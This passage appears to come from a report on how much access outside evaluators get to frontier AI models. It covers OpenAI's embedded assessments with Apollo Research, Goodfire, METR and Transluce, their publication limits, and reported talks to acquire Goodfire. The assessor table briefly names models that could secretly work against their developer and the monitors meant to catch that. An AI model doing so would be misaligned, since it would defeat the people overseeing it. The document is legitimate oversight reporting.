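Companies can narrow the gap by giving outsiders access to their models. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it API access that included the raw chain of thought and a version of the model that METR calls "railfree". METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR's list of what it received does not include weights or activations.

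In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month the company set out four priority areas and seven principles for assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company.

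*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of each assessment. The table combines these descriptions with information from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
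| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; OpenAI's monitors | Samples from checkpoints, and records of training, tests and monitoring | After OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, past transcripts | Its own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

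Transluce, a nonprofit, has published the most detailed terms. Its staff have six weeks of access from early December. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI also approves the people who take part and can refuse requests for further access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in an unreleased model, it could include this in the full version that goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would not see it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

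AI safety researchers made the same complaint about the programme as a whole. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessments were very narrow in scope and that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

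According to Mowshowitz, Altman had made his promise in response to Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Such evaluators would not necessarily study a model's internals. METR's November report on Anthropic, for instance, was about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Of OpenAI's four assessments, only Goodfire's is explicitly about model internals. A university group can't simply sign up to do the same, and other researchers can check an assessor's findings about an OpenAI checkpoint only if the company gives them access too. The Bristol group, by contrast, could test sparse autoencoders on Pythia because anyone can download it.

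### Goodfire's talks with OpenAI

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand the security breaches. The talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the Qwen neuron study.

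A sale to OpenAI would have ended the independence of Goodfire, one of the few organisations outside the frontier developers with the staff and computing power to study large models in depth. OpenAI would then have decided whether Goodfire's work on open models continued and whether to publish it. Individual researchers, such as Hoagy Cunningham and Subhash Kantamneni, had already moved from outside groups to Anthropic.

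The reported price also suggests that a frontier developer now considers interpretability expertise worth billions of dollars. Few universities or nonprofits could match the salaries that valuation supports, so outside groups may lose the researchers they train, even if no company buys a whole laboratory.

Mowshowitz wrote on 28 November that Goodfire had reportedly turned down an acquisition by OpenAI because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. That left the embedded assessment, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. Goodfire is still a separate company, but Anthropic is an investor and OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its assessment. A count of papers by affiliation would list Goodfire's results under start-ups and show neither connection.
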